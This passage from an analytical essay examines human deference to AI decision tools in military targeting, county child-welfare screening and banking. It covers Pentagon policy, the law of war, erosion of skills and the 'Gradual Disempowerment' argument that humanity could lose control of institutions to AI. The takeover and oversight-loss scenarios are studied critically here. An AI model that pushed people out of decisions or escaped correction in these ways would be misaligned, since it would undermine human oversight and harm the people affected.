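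Kane and Chaudhry describe the 30 days as a deadline for adopting new models. Hegseth's wording requires only that the arrangements with vendors make adoption possible in that time, so a unit could have a new model available after 30 days and go on testing it for another 60. Kane and Chaudhry also report that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects, so adoption may be slower than the strategy implies.

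The funding rules could do more to encourage deference than the 30-day target. Hegseth ordered officials to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on those measures. He also ordered a budget review of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems.

Staff can use a system without following its advice. If two targeting teams consult the software on all of their 100 cases, both have a usage rate of 100%, even if one rejects its advice 15 times and the other never does. The second team would score higher if officials counted only accepted recommendations as use, but there is no evidence that they do. The rule on exercises is a more immediate worry. A unit that wants to practise planning by hand may have to justify the cost, though it could run the same exercise with AI and then without it.

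On 5 June, President Trump added to the pressure for speed by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the memorandum a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Trump told military and intelligence agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that their AI systems are reliable and controllable. He gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods and set up a curriculum on what AI can and can't do. Commanders remain "responsible and accountable", although that passage is about civil liberties and privacy, not mistakes in targeting.

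The public text of the memorandum gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can bring in new models quickly. It also requires three senior officials to write a joint strategy for assurance, the work of checking that systems are safe to rely on. Kane and Chaudhry claim that the memorandum gives no office responsibility for assurance and requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but the public text contains no such deadline. The criticism about money is fairer, since the memorandum directs no funding to assurance.

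The Pentagon's AI oversight office, the Responsible AI Division, has been short of staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in October that the division had filled only three of its ten posts by February. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April.

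The GAO also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common this uncertainty is. But without monitoring, staff would not learn that a system had got worse.

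### When AI acts and people watch

The Pentagon has come closest to making deference official in its targeting doctrine, which it revised in April 2026 but did not publish. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on the future. At present a human starts each action, but the chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that fast wars may require completely autonomous systems.

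That change would reverse what happens to actions that staff have no time to review. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them wrong, and staff can review 600, picked at random. Those 600 will include about 30 of the wrong ones, and with a catch rate of 40%, staff stop 12 and let 18 through. If every action needs approval, the other 400 have to wait. If actions go ahead unless somebody stops them, the 20 wrong ones among those 400 also go ahead, which makes 38. The number of mistakes more than doubles even though the machine and the staff perform no worse. However, requiring approval also holds up 380 sound actions, which in missile defence could lead to more deaths than the mistakes would.

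So far this is a plan. The doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

### The Nellis test and smaller staffs

Officers can also lose the practical ability to disagree if too few people are left to prepare an alternative. The case for smaller staffs draws on a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. An AI system drew up plans for a complex operation in less than a minute, and 97% of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable, according to War on the Rocks, an American site for defence commentary. "Viable" meant roughly that a plan could work with the available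 fuel and forces, so the score does not show whether the plan was a good idea.

The test conditions also favoured the machine. A single vendor had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand, and the trial lasted two weeks. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", which experienced planners still had to finish.

Taken at face value, the result favours deference. If 3 plans in 100 are unworkable and reviewers catch 60% of those, they remove 1.8 bad plans, so they do net harm if they also reject more than about 1.9% of the 97 sound ones. But if messy wartime data cut the share of viable plans to 70%, the same reviewers could reject almost 26% of the sound plans before doing net harm. (This treats rejecting a sound plan and accepting a bad one as equally harmful, which will often be wrong.) A force that sized its staff on the Nellis figures could therefore have too few reviewers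 when it needs them most.

A War on the Rocks article proposes cutting mainly the people who gather data and prepare briefings, and keeping the experienced officers who can challenge the results. A smaller headquarters is easier to move and hide. The article warns that officers may trust a polished plan they did not build, that staff who have stopped planning by hand may be helpless when the network fails, and that an enemy could feed the system decoys. It recommends that the Pentagon try the idea at one headquarters first.

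The proposal leaves open where future experienced officers will come from, since many of today's learned by doing the work it would cut. Suppose a headquarters has 60 junior analysts, who serve five years each, and 15 experienced officers, three of whom leave every year. Twelve juniors finish each year, and the headquarters can promote the best three to fill the vacancies. If it cuts the juniors to 15, only three finish each year, and it must promote them all. Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and Aegis, has warned in *Foreign Affairs* about hollowing out human judgment in this way. A commander with such a staff would follow the machine even without an order to do so, because nobody around him could produce another plan in time.

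This is also a forecast. One headquarters could run a trial to test it, cutting off the AI without warning once a quarter and timing how long the staff take to produce a workable plan.

### The triage trap

With fewer people preparing options, software determines more of what a commander sees. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, distinguishes this problem from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the system has filtered out all but one target, and the commander can only approve or reject it.

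Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, gives an example from an exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was watching a hotel's cameras for a man from the other team. The man lowered his head, wore a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system did not recognise him and gave that camera a low priority, so his escape went unnoticed until another sensor suggested that he had left. An analyst then rewound the footage and identified him by his uneven walk.

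The two problems are less distinct than Talbert suggests. Anyone who looked could have seen the footage, so the hotel case resembles an ordinary omission error. Human staffs have always filtered options too, and a general who sees three plans rarely hears about the ten his staff dropped. But he can ask a staff officer what she left out and why, which he can't do with software that keeps no record of the options it rejected.

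Talbert's main remedy is for doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations or other targets. Whether this helps depends on how well the commander chooses. Suppose the system's first choice is right 80% of the time, and the right answer is among its first three 95% of the time. A commander who sees only the first choice and always approves it is right in 80% of cases. A commander who sees all three, and picks the right answer 80% of the time when it is there, is right in only 76%. To do better with three choices than by always approving the first, he has to pick the right answer more than 84% of the time when it is there. An army that shows its commanders more options therefore also has to maintain their skill at choosing.

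### What the Pentagon means by human judgment

The US Department of Defense's main rule on human control is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told reporters including Breaking Defense (2023).

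In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, American officials explained that the "appropriate" level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. A captain might exercise enough judgment by deciding to switch on an automatic missile defence for ten minutes, even if he approves none of its shots. This is reasonable for incoming missiles. But since the clause concerns what a weapon allows people to do, a screen with a working "reject" button could arguably satisfy it even if nobody ever pressed the button.

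The directive also fits decision support poorly. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and rank them. Maven produces lists of targets but fires nothing, so it is doubtful whether the directive covers it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking detection to attack should itself count as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

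The definitions create an incentive much like the one in European data protection law, where adding a human signature could exempt a decision from the rule. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So a weapon that fires only at targets an operator has chosen gets less scrutiny, even if the operator accepts each of the machine's suggestions within seconds.

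In his June memorandum, Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by late October. It has also revealed little about how it applies the existing one, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Because the directive is department policy and not statute, the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive parts of it, though there is no public sign that it has tried.

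Congress could put the requirement beyond the board's reach. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and let operators intervene, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise such judgment. That would cover systems like Maven, but the bill does not specify what the judgment must involve. The bill was not yet law on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards.

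### Feasible precautions and the reasonable commander

The law of war already limits what a commander can leave to a machine. The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian, and take all feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

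A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A commander with a day to plan a strike on a warehouse can probably get a fresh satellite picture, but a crew with 40 seconds before a missile hits can't.

Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The German general Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to follow him. They did not, but an American tribunal acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because the danger had looked real to him. In 2003, in the *Galić* case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

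These rules could one day oblige a commander to justify overriding a machine. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. AI could become one of those means. Suppose staff propose 500 targets that are in fact civilian buildings. Analysts fail to recognise 50 of them as civilian, but a well-tested system would miss only ten. A commander who had the system and left it off could hardly claim to have done everything feasible. If he switched it on, received a warning and attacked anyway, investigators would ask why. This argument is as speculative as the similar prediction that doctors will have to follow a machine once it diagnoses better than they do, since no international court has yet faulted a commander for overriding AI.

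However, Article 57 only restrains attacks. A commander may break the law by ignoring a machine's warning that a building is a school, but not by ignoring its recommendation to bomb a barracks, although he may have to answer to his superiors for that. The law would therefore push commanders to follow the machine mainly when it recommends against a strike, and that kind of deference would usually benefit civilians.

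Civilians would not benefit if the absence of a warning came to count as proof that a commander had verified the target. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows how this might happen. American officials had picked the wrong building, and the databases of protected sites still listed the embassy at its old address. Three people died. The committee that reviewed the bombing concluded that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not face criminal charges because another agency had misinformed them. This was fair to the crew, who could not check an address from the air. But if investigators treated software the same way, everyone involved could claim to have trusted the previous step. The UN investigators who examined the Minab strike, however, did not accept an outdated record as an excuse.

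### Replies to the legal argument

One reply is that a system's average accuracy does not settle whether relying on it was reasonable. The figures in the example come from tests, and an enemy may be using decoys that the testers never tried, so a commander needs evidence from conditions like his own. Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, also warn that reliance on these systems can erode the human judgment that the duty of precaution depends on. If so, a system could be more accurate than any analyst and still make the targeting process less careful, for example by producing more targets than anyone can check.

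Another reply is that the duty is personal. Article 57 binds people who plan or decide on attacks, and a program cannot stand trial. Commanders have always relied on scouts, analysts and radar, so the duty can't require a commander to verify every target himself. More plausibly, he must have good grounds for relying on a source and must act on evidence that it is wrong. If an operator sees children at a site that the system lists as a barracks, the commander must stop the attack, however good the system's record is. An order to follow the system in every case would therefore be unlawful.

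The law is less clear about an operator who never looked, because he has broken the rule only if looking was feasible. A faster campaign gives him less time, so he can feasibly do less. Lack of time is a convincing excuse when the enemy sets the pace, as with an incoming missile, but a much weaker one when commanders chose to attack 1,000 targets in a day and could have attacked 500.

Commanders also have less to fear from the courts than doctors do. Relatives of people killed in air strikes can seldom sue, and prosecutors usually have to prove more than carelessness. If deference becomes a legal expectation in war, it will probably do so through rules of engagement and internal inquiries. A military lawyer might, for instance, advise a commander to record a reason whenever he overrides a warning. If he could accept an all-clear without recording a reason, only overriding the machine would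 again require paperwork.

### Training, doctrine and the UN weapons talks

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members need to recognise when they should not hand a decision to a machine. The curriculum that Trump ordered could teach this, but awareness alone did not protect Skitka's students. Practice with planted errors and broken networks has a better chance of working. Hegseth could help at no cost by exempting exercises without AI from his budget review.

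For deliberate strikes, Talbert wants one person to find the target and another to authorise the attack. The second person would state in one sentence why the target qualifies, so that approval takes a little effort. Talbert would also hide the system's confidence score until the analyst had recorded a first judgment. It would be better to hide the system's recommendation until then too. Talbert accepts that some of these steps would be impractical in missile defence, and that people under pressure could end up writing the required sentence by rote.

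Doctrine could also define human judgment by results, such as the share of machine errors that people catch. The Senate committee's bill would create a central record of system failures and near misses. Near misses include some of the errors that people caught, so the record would be a first step towards measuring that share. It would leave out the errors that nobody noticed, so the Pentagon would also have to recheck a random sample of approved targets.

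In international texts, governments have made more progress on agreeing language than on accepting obligations. More than 50 countries have endorsed a political declaration, launched by the United States in 2023, under which personnel should be trained to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers military AI in general, including decision support, but is not binding.

The UN talks cover a narrower range of weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, and its mandate runs until the treaty's review conference, due in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of that year. But the group works by consensus, and the United States and Russia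 have resisted binding rules.

Even a successful treaty might do little to reduce deference. The group's drafts cover weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention, so they would probably not apply to an officer who approves a list of targets from Maven without reading it. Campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control", a stronger phrase than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Regulators of recruitment software have found that a word like "meaningful" needs a test of what the reviewer did. Such a test would require records that armed forces seldom let outsiders see.

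## How deference spreads between organisations and becomes hard to reverse

Armed forces are few and mostly write their own rules, but county offices, hospitals and banks are numerous and watch one another. If the invented county's rule on overrides seems to work, its neighbours will soon hear about it, even if only from the vendor.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three routes, coercive, mimetic and normative, by which organisations in the same field become alike. Coercion comes from a body that an organisation depends on. Kentucky's legislature, for example, ordered judges to consider risk scores, though the judges soon drifted back towards their old habits. In the mimetic route, an organisation copies another because it doesn't know what works. A county with no statistician might buy risk-scoring software because a neighbouring county seems pleased with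 it.

Professional training is the normative route by which deference spreads. In 1998 the US Naval Academy cut its course on navigating by the stars and added lessons on computer navigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). Its graduates then took the habit of relying on computers to the ships they joined, whatever the captain preferred.

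When organisations copy each other's decisions, the evidence for a system can look stronger than it is. Suppose one county tests the software on 500 old reports, and 19 others buy it because that county recommends it. The vendor can truthfully tell the next customer that 20 counties use it, but only one of them has tested it. If that test was flawed, all 20 counties have relied on it.

Organisations don't always converge. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, argues that three decades of research on how institutions grow alike neglected how they diverge. The US Army and Navy, for instance, taught their crews opposite habits with similar machines. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe how a recommendation can become a default that staff must justify overriding, much as in the county. But they present this as an illustration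 and say researchers still have to find out how far such practices spread.

### When skipping a check becomes normal

A practice can also spread without anyone officially adopting it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase *normalisation of deviance* in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. Each shuttle came back safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

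Suppose the county's manual requires caseworkers to read the whole file before they close a report, but they begin to close low-scoring reports unread. If one unread file in 2,000 leads to serious harm, an office that skips 500 a year has a 78% chance of getting through the first year without any, and a 47% chance of getting through three. By then, recruits have learned from their colleagues that nobody reads low-scoring files. A manager who visits from the next county will copy what she sees people do, even if it breaks the manual's rules. More accurate software makes the quiet period longer. If one unread file in 10,000 leads to serious harm, the chance of three years without any is 86%.

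### Why returning gets more expensive

The county now handles 450 reports a day with ten caseworkers. It would need 19 caseworkers to read every file at 20 minutes each. The finance department has already spent the savings, so the nine extra salaries would look like a new expense. Some of the people who could train the recruits have left. The county might not know what it has lost, just as the accounting firm discovered its own loss only after it stopped using its software.

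Contracts and data also make deference harder to reverse. The county may owe the vendor three more years of fees, and its records of each family may exist only as codes that the vendor's software can read. If the old forms had a box for the caseworker's own assessment and the new ones don't, nobody can look up how staff used to reason about similar families.

Competition can also discourage a bank from going back to having people review loan applications. If the bank then takes three days to answer, customers can go to a rival that answers in a minute. Every bank might prefer slower and more careful decisions, but none wants to be the only slow one. A regulator could solve this by requiring all banks to have people review applications.

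*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) tries to account for such risks before a bank automates a job. Its protocol, from the Santander banking group's AI lab, scores the likely loss of unwritten knowledge and the expense of restoring human oversight, among other risks. It also warns of "automation debt" when automated steps make up at least 80% of the working time in a process, because each step may be safe to automate alone, but automating them together leaves nobody able to run the process by hand.

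The warning does not appear, however, if regulation requires a person at even one step. In one of the paper's examples, a loan process is 80% automated and a human supervises the rest, so there is no warning. This exemption seems too generous, because required review easily becomes a formality. The protocol's weights also come from discussions inside the lab, and its cases are simplified, so it works better as a checklist than as a measurement.

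### The lost comparison

Before the county can decide whether to go back, it has to know how well the software is doing. This gets harder to judge as staff stop making their own decisions.

Suppose a small county receives 10,000 reports a year, and 500 of them concern a child in danger. The software flags 400 of these and gives the other 100 a low score. At first, caseworkers judge every report themselves. They visit some low-scoring families and find 60 of the 100 children. The county's records then show 460 children in danger, of whom the software missed 60, or 13%. The true figure is 20%, but the county at least knows there is a problem.

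Later, staff follow the score every time. Nobody visits a low-scoring family, so nobody finds a child whom the software missed. Then an update makes the software worse:

| | Children found through high scores | Children found despite low scores | Software's miss rate in the records | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff judge every report | 400 | 60 | 13% | 20% |
| Staff follow the score | 400 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
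| Staff follow the score after the bad update | 300 | 0 | 0% | 40% |

Once staff stop checking the software's scores, nobody records its mistakes, so its record looks perfect even if it gets worse. The manager sees only that the county is finding fewer children in danger, and may conclude that families are doing better. If the vendor retrains the software on these records, it will learn that low-scoring families are safe, because the records contain no evidence that they aren't.

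The county would still learn about some of the missed children from hospitals or the police, but late, and mostly in the worst cases. Researchers also depend on human disagreement. If every bail judge had followed the algorithm, researchers would have had no differing decisions to compare with it.

### "Gradual Disempowerment"

Some researchers fear that whole societies could develop this kind of dependence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, the published version of "Gradual Disempowerment", that humanity could lose control of its institutions without any AI system seizing power.

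Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, competition pushes each organisation to use fewer people. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less to fear from a strike and less reason to listen to its citizens. Politicians may still pass the laws, but AI systems would advise them on what to pass and write the text. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's influence in others, since citizens who have lost their economic power find it harder to demand political change. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

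*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, objects that somebody would still own the companies and run the governments. If AI systems are aligned, roughly that they serve people's interests, their owners can ask for truthful warnings and act on them. By this reasoning, most citizens might lose their influence to a few people, but everyone would lose it only if AI systems were misaligned. But it may make little difference to a family that can't contest a score whether a few executives control the software or nobody does.

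Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An AI system that does what its developer wants could still help push other people out of decisions, though one that reliably served everybody's interests would be much less likely to. The notes also argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. This extends the case for following a better machine from single decisions to whole governments.

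Another objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. That is probably true of falling wages, which people would notice and protest about. It is less convincing for the quality of decisions, because the invented county's records looked better as its software got worse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also organise, resist and reinterpret what is happening to them, and he expects serious social conflict long before they could quietly become irrelevant. Institutions have reversed course before. Poland, for example, abolished its profiling of the unemployed, though for legal reasons.

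The evidence is much stronger for the early steps of the argument than for the later ones. Experiments show that people often follow a usually reliable machine even when it is wrong, and a few workplace studies suggest that organisations can lose skills by relying on machines. The idea that governments listen less to citizens when they don't need their taxes rests mainly on comparisons with states that live on oil revenue, which differ from other states in many ways. The claim that losses in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another until nobody could undo them is a forecast.

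### How the US Navy returned to the stars

To find a ship's position from the stars, a navigator measures their height above the horizon with a sextant, notes the exact time, and does some calculation. A skilled navigator can get within about a mile and a half of the ship's true position. By 1995, the Global Positioning System (GPS) could get within feet, so there were good reasons to drop the older method.

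The Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation in stages. After the Naval Academy cut its full course in 1998, students still learned to use a sextant but let a computer do the calculation, according to TheBlaze (2015), which drew on older newspaper reports. The Navy dates the end of teaching at the Academy to 2006, the same year it ended celestial training across the fleet.

The Navy also brought the training back gradually, starting with ships' navigators in 2011. The Academy resumed teaching it in 2015 on instructions from the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer. In *Charting a New Course*, the Navy's own account, Arneson (2015) mentions cyberattacks but says that electrical faults and failing satellites are more likely to cause a loss of GPS. Michigan Public (2016) reported that investigators had partly blamed electronic navigation for at least one Navy ship running aground.

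Several things made the return easier. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching the subject and shared its materials. The Naval Academy had kept its old $1,500 sextants when people asked for them. The method was in textbooks, and because navigators' training had lapsed for only five years, many officers who had learned it must still have been serving. A longer gap would have been riskier. A private foundation that preserved the skill, and had more than 500 navigators at its peak, closed in 2002. Its founder told the Los Angeles Times that the old navigators had all died.

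A student of celestial navigation can also check her answer against GPS within seconds, while a caseworker who practises without the score may wait months to learn whether she was right. The Navy could keep using GPS, so it lost no speed and needed no larger crews.

The return to celestial navigation took little time because it was modest in scope. The Academy added three hours to an existing course, and most students did not learn to use a sextant, according to Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine. The Navy's school for surface officers at Newport taught the full method, including sextant practice, in 26 hours. In 2026 Newport's course for navigators took seven weeks, up from five the year before, though it covers much more than celestial navigation.

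The Navy's results from this are mixed. The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* reports that during a deployment in 2021–22, the crew of the USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to the San Diego area in six days without GPS or electronic systems. But Walt O'Donnell, who supervises the Newport course, was on board, and a crew without him might have done less well.

Since 2015 the Navy has also required ships to practise celestial navigation every day. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 of his students whether they had ever done this daily practice, and fewer than half said yes, according to a 2025 article in the naval magazine *Proceedings* quoted in Buppert's *Back to Basics*. Most admitted that they dropped it first when paperwork piled up. The poll was informal, but it fits Vaughan's account well, because a navigator who skips the practice on a day when GPS works suffers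 no harm.

By 2026 the commander of the Navy's surface forces had ordered all ships to practise celestial navigation when they cross open ocean, according to *Steering the Fleet*, a report from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The skill could therefore be recovered, but the Navy was still trying to make it a habit more than a decade after the Academy resumed teaching it.

### Keeping a way back

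An organisation can prepare for a return to human judgment with a *sunset clause*, which ends a permission on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The county council could let staff use the score as the default for three years, then require a new vote. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues include a similar date in their protocol. If they project that the risk of automating a job will pass the limit in three years, they approve the automation now and require a review at that point.

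A sunset clause is weak by itself. A council that has no evidence of how well the software performs, and no staff who can work without it, will renew the permission every time. The vendor's contract should end on the same date and require the vendor to hand over the county's data in a form that other software can read.

To get the evidence, the county could have caseworkers decide a randomly chosen share of reports without seeing the score, while the software scores them in the background. If the small county did this for 1,000 of its 10,000 reports, the software would miss about ten children in danger in that sample, and caseworkers who catch 60% of its misses would find six. After the bad update, they would find about 12. A figure that high would occur by chance only about one year in 50, so the manager would have good reason to investigate. If the county sampled only 200 reports, the number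 found would rise from about one to about two, and he would learn almost nothing.

The sample takes about eight weeks of one person's time a year. Its accuracy depends on how many reports are sampled, not what share, so a county with 100,000 reports a year would need to sample only 1%. Some families would get a worse decision if the software is better than the caseworkers. The county could reduce that harm by checking the score after the caseworker records her decision, and visiting if either the score or her decision supports a visit, but it would then make more needless visits.

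It also needs a minimum number of people who can work unaided. To handle the most urgent third of its 450 daily reports during a failure, the larger county would need seven people to read 150 files at 20 minutes each. If one of the seven leaves each year and training takes two years, two more must always be in training. The county should test them on old cases with the score hidden, since the Navy's experience suggests that a written requirement to practise is not enough.

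The random sample is too small to maintain the skill of these seven. Split between them, 1,000 reports a year come to about three a week each, or less than 2% of a normal caseload. In the earlier model of skill, even one file in ten was far too little to maintain it. Checking the software therefore takes far fewer cases than keeping people skilled enough to replace it.

That makes minimum staffing the most expensive of these measures and an obvious target for the next round of cuts. Counties could share the cost by paying for one joint team, much as the Naval Academy drew on a school that had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. The team could train recruits and check samples for 20 counties, but it could not take over from all 20 if the same software failed in all of them at once.
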